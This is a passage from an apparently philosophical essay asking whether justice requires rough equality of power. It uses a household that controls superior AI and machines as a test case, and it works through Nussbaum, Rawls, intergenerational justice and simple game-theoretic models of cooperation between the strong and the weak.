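
Control could instead be divided. Simpson describes a nuclear launch that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same moment. Suppose the household's machines obeyed only when three siblings agreed. A rash attack would be less likely, but the neighbours would still be safe only as long as the siblings did not agree to attack. Giving one of the keys to the hundred households would help them much more, because nobody could then use the machines against them without their consent. This would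 work only as long as the siblings could not make a new key or build other machines. Rost thinks any workable arrangement for governing with superintelligent AI would need several systems that check one another.

An outside enforcer would have to be at least as strong as the household. If a state had comparable AI, the household would no longer be overwhelmingly strong, but the state might dominate everyone. Pettit wants citizens to control the state well enough that when a decision goes against them, they can put it down to tough luck rather than ill will. According to Simpson, though, that control ultimately depends on the people's readiness to resist, and a government with an automated army might have little reason to fear resistance.

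Perhaps machines could do the enforcing. Simpson suggests in passing that machines might one day protect people without depending on anyone's will. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms could reduce domination by government because algorithms have no wills and leave less to officials' discretion, provided they do not merely transmit their creators' will. One can imagine machines that take orders from nobody and guard every boundary in the valley, including the household's.

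But if someone could reprogram the guards, that person would hold the power. If nobody could, and the machines learned and acted for themselves, Lazar thinks they might be exercising power over people in their own right. Sparrow argues that even an AI that would certainly never want to harm us would dominate us, unless its design made it unable to harm us. He doubts that we could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he warns that making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistakes in them.

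The effective remedies work by making the household less than overwhelmingly strong. So on the republican view, a kind holder of superior AI can cure the domination only by giving up some of his power in a way he can't easily reverse. He might reasonably object that someone worse would take the power he gave up. If so, on Lazar's distinction, the good he does could justify his keeping the power for now. His neighbours would still have a complaint, and he would owe them whatever share of control he could safely give them.

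## People and animals that equality-based theories leave out

Republicans assume that people keep an equal standing when they lose their power, and a follower of Hume can deny this. Nobody can observe standing directly, but many beings who can neither threaten the strong nor repay them already live among us. Most people have firm views about what we owe to some of them, and philosophers use these views as evidence. If we are surer that a group has claims of justice than we are of a theory that implies it has none, we should change the theory.

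According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, people with disabilities, particularly intellectual ones, have served as a "limit case" for theories that base justice on a contract. A theorist whose theory excludes them can accept the result, as Gauthier did, say that we owe them kindness rather than justice, or question whether justice covers them. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, suggested that the usual arguments for compensating natural disadvantages may not apply to people who have lacked self-consciousness since birth and hardly respond to anyone.

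The verdicts can also count more strongly against a power requirement than for one. If we owe justice to a woman who will never speak, then someone can have claims without having power. But in most of the standard cases, those who cannot resist also cannot reason about rules. If we decide that we owe no justice to a cow, that may be because of its limited mind, so we learn little about whether its weakness matters.

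### Nussbaum's three frontiers

Martha Nussbaum made the best-known argument of this kind in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), which developed lectures she had published as *Beyond the Social Contract* (2004). She argued that social contract theories deal badly with people who have disabilities, people in other nations, and animals. She mainly criticized Rawls's theory of justice because she thought it was the strongest available.

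In her view, contract theories merge the question of who makes the principles of justice with the question of whom the principles are for. Contract theorists imagine people choosing rules for their own life together, so the people who choose the rules are also the people the rules protect. The choosers must be able to reason. They also need a motive to agree, so the theorists assume that the choosers are roughly equal in power and will all gain. Anyone who cannot reason well enough, or who would need more from the others than she contributes, is therefore missing from both groups.

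We can separate the question of who makes the rules from the question of whom they protect. Adults, for example, write the laws that protect babies from neglect. Nussbaum grants that Rawls's veil of ignorance makes the choosers treat one another fairly, but she thinks that rough equality and mutual gain still settle whom the choosers represent. The assumption of equal power may therefore have helped decide who is behind the veil, even if the people there have no use for it.

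### Why Rawls postponed disability

When Nussbaum wrote about Sesha Kittay, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, Sesha was in her late twenties and had cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. She loved music and hugged her parents, but she would never walk, talk or read. Other people had to wash, dress and feed her, and nobody could expect her to repay the cost of that care.

Rawls's theory initially leaves out people whose abilities fall outside the normal range. Even behind the veil of ignorance, the people choosing the principles of justice know that their own abilities fall within that range. Rawls called care for people outside it "a pressing practical question" and left it to legislators, who take it up after the basic principles are in place. He postponed even the question of care for temporary disabilities caused by illness and accident, although anyone might want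 insurance against those.

Rawls could apparently have fixed this by putting disability behind the veil of ignorance too, but Nussbaum thinks he had reasons not to. One is that he identified the worst-off people by income and wealth alone, and that measure fails if a wheelchair user can be much worse off than a neighbour with the same income. Another is cost. Many disabled people could work if employers and builders made room for them, and she notes that nobody builds stairs that only giants could climb. But she concedes that rebuilding workplaces and streets for a small number of people usually costs more than their extra work brings in, so a contract for mutual gain gives the majority no reason to pay. Sesha also lacks the two moral capacities that Rawls used to define a citizen, so she would be outside the contract even if her care cost nothing.

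Rawls wrote that we obviously have a duty towards all human beings, however severe their disabilities, but he did not say whether it is a duty of justice. Nussbaum objects that on his scheme the legislators would be acting out of charity. American courts have taken a firmer view. In *Mills v. Board of Education* (1972), a federal court treated schooling as something disabled children could demand. It held that the District of Columbia could not exclude them from its schools because of the expense, and that if money was short, the shortage must not fall more heavily on them than on other children.

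Samuel Freeman, who edited Rawls's collected papers, argued in a 2006 review of Nussbaum's book that she had made Rawls too much like Hobbes or Gauthier. In Freeman's reading, Rawls treats reciprocity as a moral idea about fair terms between people who work together, not as a bargain to escape a state of nature. Freeman also argued that principles for dividing what people produce together need not cover everything we owe one another, and that natural duties of respect and aid already protect people who produce nothing. This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls left disabled people without protection. It is less convincing about their share of society's wealth, which still depends on a later decision by others.

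### Repairs that look for a contribution

Some philosophers have tried to keep reciprocity as a requirement and show that disabled people meet it. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that reciprocity requires a fitting return, which need not equal what a person received, and that people who rely on reciprocity have reason to help one another stay able to take part. Christie Hartley widened the idea of a contribution so that people with severe intellectual disabilities who can respond to others contribute to relationships, and to a society based on mutual respect, even if they never earn a wage.

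*Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis 2005) replaces bargaining with trust. People often cooperate because they rely on one another, without negotiating terms, and many people who could never negotiate can still trust and be trusted. In *The Disabled Contract*, Jonas-Sébastien Beaudry calls this the best contractarian argument for including people with severe intellectual disabilities. But in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, he concludes that even recent revisions of contractarian theory either fail to give such people a robust moral status or make that status derivative or contingent.

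A case from Nussbaum shows the problem with making a person's status depend on whether others benefit from them. Jamie Bérubé, a small boy with Down syndrome, attended an ordinary preschool, and his father argued that the other children gained at least as much from his being there as he did. Suppose researchers found that his classmates had gained nothing. It would be strange to conclude that Jamie had lost his claim to a place.

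### Stark's repair

In *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* (2007), Cynthia Stark accepts that some people will never contribute in the usual sense but tries to give them a claim anyway. She uses the stages in which Rawls applied his theory. The parties behind the veil of ignorance choose general principles, imaginary delegates then write a constitution, and legislators fill in the details. Stark lets the parties, but not the delegates, assume that everyone can cooperate. Because each delegate might turn out to be unable to work, the delegates would guarantee everyone food, shelter, clothing and transport at the highest level the earlier principles allow.

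Stark keeps the assumption at first because of Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities of wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. If that principle covered everybody, it would distribute wealth without regard to who had helped produce it or who had unusual needs. Stark thinks both matter, so she applies the principle only to people who cooperate and meets the needs of the rest through the guaranteed minimum.

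Some delegates would unknowingly represent people like Sesha who could not understand a justification. These delegates act as trustees, an idea Stark credits to Hartley. Nussbaum had already rejected such trustees in Rawls's original position, because dependent people would then count only through someone else's concern for them. Another worry is that cooperators settle the main principles before anyone considers the people who cannot cooperate. Stark replies that the minimum has to come out of what cooperators produce, and that we can revise the principles if the minimum turns out too low.

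*Contractarianism and cooperation* (2009) calls equality of ability an appendage with no function in Rawls's theory. The paper interprets Rawls as holding that persons have claims of justice whether or not they can cooperate, and that reciprocity governs only relations among those who do. On this interpretation, something like Hume's condition still matters, but it affects only how people who cooperate divide what they produce.

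### Unequal nations

Nations differ enormously in power, but people in weak countries have the same capacities as people in strong ones, including the ability to reason, work, and make and keep promises. This makes international justice a cleaner test of the equality condition than disability or the treatment of animals.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls's main work on the subject, representatives of liberal peoples agree on terms for dealing with one another without knowing how strong their own countries are. Representatives of "decent" peoples, who are not liberal but respect basic human rights and consult their members, then accept the same terms. Under these terms, peoples must keep treaties, respect one another's independence, fight only in self-defence, and honour a short list of human rights. They must also help "burdened" societies, whose conditions prevent them from running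 decent institutions. This duty ends once such a society can manage its own affairs, and Rawls required no further sharing of wealth between peoples.

Nussbaum objects that the parties to Rawls's international agreement are far from equal. In 2000, output per person was $34,142 in the United States, $2,358 in India and $1,602 in Bangladesh. She argues that if Rawls keeps rough equality and mutual gain as conditions, he must leave out India and Bangladesh, although both meet his other criteria, because rich countries have too little to gain from treating them as equals. If he includes them, he needs another account of why peoples cooperate. She also disputes his view that a country's wealth depends mainly on its own culture and institutions, since the international economy puts heavy burdens on poor countries.

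A defender of Rawls can plausibly take the second option. Behind the veil of ignorance, representatives of peoples have the same reason to protect the weak that individuals have. The duty to help burdened societies also suggests that Rawls did not think duties are owed only to those who can repay them. But taking this option means giving up rough equality as a condition of justice between peoples, which is most of what Nussbaum wanted Rawls to admit.

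Suppose the group with superior AI declares itself an independent state. If we treat it and its neighbours as two peoples, Rawls's principles forbid the group to attack them, require it to keep its old promise about the river valley if that promise was a treaty, and require it to help rebuild the neighbours' institutions if those collapse. But the principles don't require it to share what its machines produce, however rich it becomes. A group might therefore secede to avoid sharing, and Rawls's principles for peoples, taken alone, seem to give the neighbours little basis for objecting.

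### Animals

Rawls thought we have duties of "compassion and humanity" to animals, but that these duties fall outside the theory of justice. Hume held a similar view about his powerless creatures. Nussbaum replies that we can feel compassion without thinking anyone has done wrong, as when someone is dying of a disease that is nobody's fault. She thinks animals also have entitlements, which cruelty violates.

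In *Animal Rights* (1998), Mark Rowlands tried to extend Rawls's theory to animals. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their class and talents because nobody deserves them. Rowlands pointed out that nobody deserves to be human or rational either, so the veil should hide those facts too. The people choosing still have to reason, but each must allow that they might turn out to be a pig, and would presumably reject factory farming. Critics can reply that Rawls designed the veil to model fairness among citizens, and that it is hard to make sense of the idea that a person might have been a pig. Rowlands doesn't need that idea to be literally true, because he uses the veil only to stop people from favouring themselves on account of advantages they did nothing to earn.

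In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka based animals' claims on their relationships with human communities. They proposed citizenship for domesticated animals, because humans brought them into society and bred them to depend on it. People who know an animal well can interpret what it wants, much as carers do for some people with intellectual disabilities. Wild animals would have something like sovereignty over their habitats, and animals such as pigeons, which live among us without belonging to anyone, would have a right to stay but not full membership. Nussbaum has moved in a similar direction. She said in a 2023 lecture that creatures who live in a place should have a say in how they live (Utah Valley University, *Dr. Martha Nussbaum Addresses 'Justice For Animals' in UVU Lecture*, 2023).

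Christine Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2018) starts from Kant, who denied that we have any duties to animals themselves. Korsgaard agrees with him that only rational beings can make moral laws together, but she asks why we think our own good is worth pursuing. When a man with a toothache looks for relief, he assumes that his pain matters because things can go well or badly for him, which is equally true of a dog, and not only because he can reason. On her account, rational beings make the moral law, but they have to count the good of creatures who had no part in making it.

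All three theories drop equality of power, but each replaces it with something different. Predation also raises a problem for them that hardly arises with people. Lions live by killing, so anyone who holds that both lions and gazelles have claims of justice has to explain whether we should intervene.

### The capabilities approach

Nussbaum's own theory starts from what a person or animal needs to live with dignity, and nobody has to be strong or useful to be entitled to it. According to the Balzan Foundation's *Nussbaum Research Project Update 2025* (2025), she holds that a nation is minimally just only if it secures a list of central capabilities to all its citizens, up to a reasonable threshold. A capability is a real opportunity, which a person may decline to use. The list has ten headings, including life, bodily health, emotional attachment, play and control over one's environment.

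The last heading covers both owning property on equal terms with others and taking an effective part in political decisions. In the valley, it would therefore protect the meadow and also support much of the republican complaint against a kind master. The automated household also could not justify taking away these entitlements by paying its neighbours. Nussbaum imagines a government that takes away free speech on Tuesdays between three and four and doubles everyone's welfare benefits in return. She thinks this trade misunderstands what a basic entitlement is, since more of one does not make up for losing another.

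The theory has several difficulties:

- Someone has to choose the list and set the thresholds. Stark, in *Respecting Human Dignity*, points out that liberals also think they owe rational citizens a justification for the principles they live under. A contract is one way to provide that. Nussbaum has to provide it for citizens who do not share her view of dignity.
- It gives a minimum and says little about how to divide anything above it. Once the hundred households have their land, their health and a vote, the theory may not settle who gets the thousand sacks of grain.
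- The duty to secure the capabilities falls at first on everyone. Nussbaum would assign most of it to institutions and suggests that rich nations give about 1% of their output to poorer ones, a figure she calls arbitrary.
- Some natural capacities do harm. For a tiger, she recommends the Bronx Zoo's solution, a large ball on a rope that the tiger can attack in place of a gazelle. That works only for animals in human care.

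She also has to explain why the strong would comply. She thinks people care about justice for its own sake, and cites the growing inclusion of disabled people as evidence. This is fairly weak evidence that the very strong would comply, because most voters have relatives who are or may become disabled, and may need the same help themselves when they are old.

### Healthy adults who have lost all leverage

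None of these philosophers was writing about people like the hundred households, who can work, reason and keep promises but have nothing that the automated household wants or fears. The theories protect such people to different degrees.

| Theory | Is equality of power still a condition? | What the hundred households could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Becker, Hartley, Silvers and Francis | No, but people must contribute or take part in some way | Uncertain, since the strong may want nothing from them |
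| Stark | Only among those who cooperate | A guaranteed minimum |
| Freeman's Rawls | At most for sharing what people produce | Respect and aid, with a doubtful claim to a share |
| *The Law of Peoples* | In effect, no | Independence and limited aid, if they count as a people |
| Rowlands | No | Whatever people would choose without knowing their own power |
| Donaldson and Kymlicka | No | Membership, or sovereignty over their own territory |
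| Korsgaard | No | Full standing as rational beings |
| Nussbaum | No | Every capability on the list, up to the threshold |

The repairs that appeal to contribution are the least successful here. They try to show that people who seem useless to others are in fact useful, but the automated household needs nothing from anyone else. The hundred households contribute a great deal to one another, which might be enough on Hartley's broad view, but the automated household can answer that they contribute nothing to *it*. The appeal to trust has a similar weakness, because a household whose machines guard everything has little need to trust its neighbours.

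Stark's repair could also cover people whose work is replaced by machines. She counts people as unable to cooperate if they could not take part given their society's level of technology, even after it had made reasonable adjustments for them. She had severe brain and spinal injuries in mind, but machines could put a healthy farmer in the same position. However, she limits the guaranteed minimum, which may not rise so high that it makes the worst-off *cooperators* poorer. If only the members of the automated household still count as cooperators, the limit protects the poorest of them, who may be very rich. Applied literally, it could forbid almost any tax on the machines. Stark is willing to revise the principles, which would presumably rule this out, but the revision would have to be large.

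Trustees may also be harder to find for the hundred households than for Sesha, whose parents are full members of her society and speak for her. The hundred households can speak for themselves, but perhaps nobody in the automated household cares about them. In that case, a status that depends on the concern of someone powerful would give them very little protection.

Theories that don't require equality of power easily cover the hundred households. If Korsgaard is right that a creature has claims because things can go well or badly for it, then healthy adults have claims, and they can also take part in making moral laws. The owner's neighbours did nothing to deserve losing their protection, even though he might reply to Rowlands that he earned his machines, unlike his species or intelligence.

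Two of these theories suggest that overwhelming power adds to a person's duties. Nussbaum observes that human beings dominate other species more completely than any person or nation has dominated other people. She thinks that leaving animals alone might have been the most respectful course without that domination, but that we owe them active protection because we now affect nearly everything they do. Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that making animals dependent on us gave us duties to them as members of our society. By the same reasoning, if the automated household's machines have destroyed its neighbours' livelihoods, the household must do more for them than stay off their land.

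A Humean can object that our views about Sesha and about poor nations may simply reflect the world in which we formed them, where the strong still need allies and fear revolts. He may be right about their origin, but Sesha herself has never been able to threaten or repay anyone, and people who think we owe her justice do not usually change their minds when they notice this. The hundred households differ from their neighbour only in power, so it would be odd to grant Sesha a claim to justice and deny them one.

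## Duties to future generations, who can neither threaten nor repay

People born two hundred years from now will presumably reason, work and keep promises as well as anyone alive today. But they could not retaliate if we left them poisoned rivers or a ruined climate, or repay us if we treated them well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, this imbalance between the living and people of the remote future is permanent. The automated household's neighbours, by contrast, may regain their power one day if its machines break down.

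We may still need future people in a sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that many of our projects and attachments presuppose that humanity will go on. A scientist working on a cure that will take a century might well give up if she learned that humanity would soon die out. But this need gives future people no bargaining power over us, because they cannot withhold what we need by refusing to be born.

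### Barry's argument

Brian Barry used this case against Hume's condition in "Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations" (1978). Brandstedt (2015), in *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, quotes his remark that "time's arrow" guarantees inequality between us and our successors, since we can affect them and they cannot affect us. In outline, the argument is:

1. If justice required rough equality of power, we could owe no justice to people who will live after us.
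2. We do owe them justice.
3. So justice does not require rough equality of power.

Barry also thought the condition led to terrible conclusions about the past. A follower of Hume would have to say that Red Cloud, a Sioux chief who wanted justice from white Americans, was wrong to think that justice applied between them at all, because rifles are superior to bows and arrows.

A defender of the condition can keep it and deny that we owe future generations justice. David Heyd, for example, concluded that saving for posterity is not a duty of justice, though we may have a duty to preserve justice itself. A Humean could say that we owe future people humanity, as we do the weak creatures. The objection therefore depends heavily on whether we do owe future people justice. Suppose a company buries poison in cheap drums, knowing that they will hold for 150 years and then leak into a town's wells.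 The company seems to wrong the people it kills just as it would if the drums leaked next week, and "unkind" is a strange word for that. The delay protects the company from revenge, but it is hard to see why that should affect the victims' complaint.

The example is about killing people, so it gives less support to the idea that future people are entitled to a share of our wealth. Duties to future people also face a complication unrelated to power, because our choices affect who will exist. The European Commission found that its Erasmus student exchanges may have led to more than a million births, and most of those children would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. A person who suffers from a polluting policy may likewise owe her existence to it, so it is unclear whether the policy made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. One answer is that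 we harm people if we cause them to live below some decent threshold, even if they would not otherwise have existed.

### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls wrote that economic benefits flow only from earlier generations to later ones, and that "This situation is unalterable, and so the question of justice does not arise." Brandstedt reads a version of this passage as an obstacle to justice between generations, but in context it seems milder. Rawls was answering Alexander Herzen and Kant, who were troubled that later generations profit from the work of earlier ones without making the same sacrifices. He replied that nobody can change the direction of time, so the direction itself is neither just nor unjust, but institutions can deal with it unjustly. He added that the present generation "cannot do as it pleases".

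He had trouble deriving this from the original position, however. The parties know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing they decide can change that. If they care only about themselves, they will therefore choose to save nothing.

In 1971 Rawls accounted for duties to future generations by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. Barry objected that people would then owe nothing to descendants they did not care about. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls dropped the assumption and relied instead on a requirement that the parties choose a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under this requirement, someone who wants to have inherited working courts and schools must agree to leave them to others. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* contains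 both the assumption and the requirement.

Rawls's principle is fairly modest. It requires each generation to save at a rate that suits its wealth, so poor societies save less. Once a society can support just institutions, people only have to maintain those institutions and what they depend on. Rawls did not think justice requires us to make our successors rich.

Rawls's later version protects future people without appealing to anything they could do for us or to us. Barry thought that a universal principle of this kind committed Rawls to giving up the circumstances of justice. Brandstedt agrees but regrets this, because he thinks it separates justice from what motivates people. Future people are in fact totally powerless over us, a condition that is only a remote hypothetical in section 22, and Rawls still concluded that they have claims.

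### Chains of overlapping generations

Because Gauthier defended mutual advantage, he could not argue this way. Instead, he pointed out that generations overlap. Each of us deals with older and younger people, who in turn deal with others we will never meet. Joseph Heath later modeled this idea, and a simplified pension shows how it works.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo belong to successive generations. Each grows 100 sacks of grain during working life and none in retirement, and grain rots too fast to store. Ada is retired while Ben works, and Ben is retired while Cleo works, but Ada dies before Cleo is born. Without a pension, each would have 100 sacks while working and then starve. So they follow a rule that workers give 20 sacks to the retired person, provided that person followed the rule when working. Everyone then has 80 sacks while working and 20 in retirement. Ben can be entirely selfish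 and still give Ada her 20 sacks, because otherwise Cleo will give him none.

The rule can even protect Cleo from Ada. If a fertiliser raised Ada's harvest to 130 sacks but left the soil barren by Cleo's time, Cleo would have no grain to give Ben. Ben would foresee this and have no reason to give any to Ada. Ada would gain 30 sacks but starve in old age, so she would not use the fertiliser.

Heath concluded that every generation has an effective threat against all the earlier ones. *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (Heath 1997) gives a real example of the chain breaking. Members of Canada's baby boom had paid too little into the Canada Pension Plan. Many expected younger people to refuse to make up the difference, so wanted to leave the plan themselves. Heath also says that in his model, the living avoid ruinous policies out of self-interest and not because they have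 an obligation to posterity. So the chain may keep Cleo's soil fertile, but it does not give her a claim against Ada.

The chain also depends on everyone growing old and needing someone younger. Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, observes that this is true even of people who live on their own savings. Their savings are only a claim on goods that younger workers still have to produce, and those workers could cheat them through hyperinflation. But if machines would feed and nurse someone in old age, he would not need Ben's 20 sacks and could ruin Cleo's soil without worrying about his pension.

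### Harms that skip a generation

The chain can fail even if everyone needs a pension. Suppose the fertiliser halves Cleo's harvest but does not affect Ben's. Cleo still pays Ben 20 of her 50 sacks, because she will need a pension herself. Ben gets his pension, so he pays Ada. In the table, Ada also pays 20 sacks to her own parent in every case.

| What Ada does | Ada's sacks, working and retired | Ben's sacks | Cleo's sacks |
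|---|---|---|---|
| Farms normally | 80, then 20 | 80, then 20 | 80, then 20 |
| Makes the soil barren by Cleo's time | 110, then 0 | 100, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Halves Cleo's harvest | 110, then 20 | 80, then 20 | 30, then 20 |

In the last row, Ada gains 30 sacks and Cleo loses 50, but each of them still does best by following the pension rule. Ben, the only one who could punish Ada, has lost nothing and might lose his own pension by breaking the rule. Cleo could announce that she will not pay anyone who tolerated Ada's fertiliser, but she would lose the pension she needs if she carried out that threat.

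Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, makes this objection to Heath with several examples. In one, four generations are alive at any time, and one generation uses a fertiliser that makes the soil useless for a single twenty-year period. People who lose a harvest still do better over their lives by cooperating, so nobody has a reason to punish the generation that used the fertiliser. The damage can last longer if more generations overlap, and with eight alive at once, as in Heath's model, it could last for six generations. Arrhenius notes that the result therefore depends on how we divide people into generations, which is largely arbitrary.

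In another of his examples, the earlier generation makes life without cooperation worse, for instance by leaving fewer fish in the rivers and less game in the forests. Later people accept very little in return for cooperating, because they would not survive otherwise. The strong can also do this to people living now, as the automated household would if it dammed its neighbours' stream before bargaining for the meadow.

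Perhaps better bargains could fill some of these gaps. In *The Climate-Pension Deal*, von Below, Dennig and Jaakkola (2016) propose that later generations compensate earlier ones for cutting emissions, leaving every generation better off than without climate policy. Cleo might be glad of such a deal. But it starts from what would happen if Ada did as she liked, so Cleo pays Ada not to damage her soil. That could be a sensible policy if Ada will not stop otherwise, but it assumes that Ada was entitled to do the damage.

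### Repaying ancestors through descendants

Reciprocity between generations need not be selfish. We have received a great deal from people who are now dead, and many people feel that we should pass something on in return. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, states this as two maxims: the present generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one, and it must hand on at least as much as it inherited. The inheritance includes knowledge and institutions as well as land and machines. A generation that hands on less free-rides on the earlier generations that kept the rule.

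Gosseries compares generations to walkers who use an unstaffed mountain hut one after another. A walker who leaves the hut as clean as he found it benefits later walkers, who may never learn his name. His duty to do so does not depend on whether they could track him down, so this view, unlike Heath's, explains the duty without relying on a threat.

It has other problems. A gift does not normally create a debt, and if our debt is to the dead, we have to explain how we can owe them anything. A first generation would have received nothing, so it could apparently squander whatever it found. Gosseries points out that every generation is a first generation with respect to its own inventions. In *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity* (2009), he also asks whether reciprocity can explain why the return should go in one direction rather than another.

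The automated household has clearly inherited a lot, since its machines depend on centuries of other people's science. But it could say that it invented the machines itself, and that it will repay the past by leaving them to its own children. Indirect reciprocity therefore gives it a reason to pass something on, but no reason to pass it to its neighbours rather than its children.

### The temptation to pass costs on

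In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner explains why people may neglect even duties they accept. He imagines generations that do not overlap, each concerned only with its own time. Such a generation will do too much that benefits it now but causes harm later, such as burning cheap coal, and too little that requires sacrifice now for later benefit. The next generation faces the same temptation, so the damage accumulates. A generation that inherits severe damage may even feel entitled to pass more harm on in self-defence. Gardiner calls this the tyranny of the contemporary.

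He thinks it describes climate policy better than the usual account, in which each country pollutes and all of them suffer for it. That account assumes that governments represent their citizens' interests for many generations to come, an assumption he finds laughable. If governments mainly serve people alive now, the polluters harm their successors more than themselves.

Gardiner blames institutions more than selfishness, since markets and governments that face elections every few years do not reflect people's concern for the future. He therefore proposes a global constitutional convention on future generations. He admits that whether people care enough is an empirical question, which experiments with future players can help answer. Better institutions can help a public that cares more about the future than its policies suggest, but they can do little about a ruler too powerful for them to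 constrain.

### How living people enforce these duties

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that parts of the 2019 climate law were unconstitutional because the law did not adequately set out how emissions would fall after 2030. The law allowed such high emissions before then that it risked forcing drastic limits on people's freedom later. The court based its ruling on the future freedom of the people who brought the case, several of them young. It said that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights, although the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations too. Parliament tightened the law within months.

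In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner to protect the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The commissioner can review what a public body does and make recommendations, but cannot overrule it. The body has to publish a response to the recommendations.

The International Court of Justice took up the question after law students from Pacific islands started a campaign and Vanuatu's government brought the matter to the United Nations. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the court said states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions and should have due regard for the interests of future generations. Advisory opinions are not binding, but courts and governments often take them seriously.

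Rawls had already argued that a majority's decision about how much to save deserves less deference because the people it harms are not yet born. In serious cases, he thought, a believer in democracy could resist that decision on their behalf through civil disobedience, or even try to circumvent it as an official.

None of this gives future people any power. It works because some living people are willing to take their side and are strong enough to get results. Brandstedt keeps rough equality as a condition of justice between generations but applies it among the living. He argues that people who would ignore the future must be unable to dominate those who would defend it. This explains well how such duties become effective, but it is less convincing about when they exist, because the company with the poison drums would not gain a right to bury them by silencing every environmentalist.

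### Neighbours who can speak but have no protector

If we owe justice to the unborn, it is hard to deny that a holder of superior AI owes it to his powerless neighbours. They already exist, so taking their land harms them now and does not raise the non-identity problem. They can also say what they want, whereas we have to guess what people will want in 2200.

This matters particularly on the will theory of rights, which Hart held. On that theory, a person has a right only if she can insist on it or waive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this excludes the unborn from having rights. The owner of the meadow can insist on her right by telling the household to keep off her land, or waive it by inviting the household on. She still has the right if the household ignores her, just as a theft victim still has a right to her purse when the thief ignores her protests.

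Love for our grandchildren probably explains some of our sense of duty to posterity, but the people drinking from the poisoned wells are strangers to the company, and we still think it wronged them. Affection matters more to whether the strong will fulfil their duties than to whether they have them. The members of the automated household may love their own descendants and feel nothing for the people next door.

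The legal protection carries over much less well than the duty. The German court could help the complainants because the government obeyed its ruling, but the household need not obey anyone. Unless its members disagree among themselves, the neighbours can appeal only to the household itself. They would do better to get a guardian with real powers while the household still needs the valley's courts, since one appointed after the machines arrive could only make recommendations.

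## What formal models say about cooperation between the strong and the weak

No court can make the automated household obey, so its neighbours' safety may depend on whether it gains by treating them well. Game theorists study such questions with simplified models in which each party does whatever brings it the highest payoff. These models can't settle whether the household has a duty to its neighbours, but they show how its reasons for cooperating change as it grows stronger.

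### Repeated exchange

Suppose two households trade every year. If the stronger one deals honestly, it gains 3 sacks of grain a year. If it cheats, it gains 5 sacks that year, but the weaker household never deals honestly with it again, and the stronger one gets only 1 sack a year from then on. Game theorists call the payoff from cooperating R (here 3), the payoff from cheating T (5) and the payoff under punishment P (1).

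Whether cheating pays depends on how much the stronger household cares about later years. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures this. If δ is 0.9, a sack next year is worth nine-tenths of a sack now. People have a low discount factor if they are impatient, or if they expect the relationship to end soon. The comparison goes like this:

- Honest trade for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
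- Cheating is worth T now and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ).
- Honesty is at least as good as cheating when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so the household cooperates if next year's grain matters at least half as much to it as this year's.

Now suppose the household buys machines, so that losing its trading partner hurts less. The threshold rises to 0.67 if P rises to 2, and to 0.8 if P rises to 2.5. At P = 3 the threshold reaches 1 and cooperation ends, because the household does as well without its partner as with it. Better weapons can also raise the threshold by increasing what the household can seize. If T rises from 5 to 9 while P stays at 1, the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.75.

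Even very patient households may not cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat every year, neither gains by being honest alone, so mutual cheating can also last forever.

### Bargaining over the gains

The threshold concerns whether the strong will cooperate, but not on what terms. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers would choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks, where a fallback is what a party gets if the talks fail. If they are dividing 10 sacks and value every sack equally, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted.

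If each household would get 2 of the 10 sacks without an agreement, splitting the other 6 equally leaves them with 5 each. If the stronger household would get 8 and the weaker one nothing, only 2 are left to split, so they end up with 9 and 1. The weaker household still gains a sack by agreeing. If the stronger one could get all 10 by itself, there would be nothing to bargain about.

The strong can also lower the other side's fallback, as the automated household would by damming its neighbours' stream. If the dam cut what the weaker household could grow alone from 2 sacks to 0, that household would accept 1 sack, half of what it would have had if the stronger household had never arrived. Mohseni (2026) stresses in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees people only their fallback, so both sides can peacefully accept an agreement that leaves the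 weaker one worse off than if they had never met. Rawls's complaint about threat advantage applies to such a bargain even if Nash's formula predicts it well.

### Protecting people who can never retaliate

In these two models, weak people are safe only if they have something to give or withhold. But in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argued that self-interested people could have reason to protect someone who has nothing, if others would stop cooperating with anyone who mistreated her. He developed the idea in his book *Strategic Justice*, and *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) explains how Vanderschraaf's game works.

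In each round, chance pairs people up. One of each pair is a provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to share. The other is either an active recipient, who can destroy the good if she rejects the offer, or an inactive one, who can do nothing. Most people change roles from round to round, but some are inactive all their lives. Everyone follows three rules:

- A provider offers half to an innocent recipient and nothing to a guilty one.
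- A person becomes guilty by offering less than half to someone innocent.
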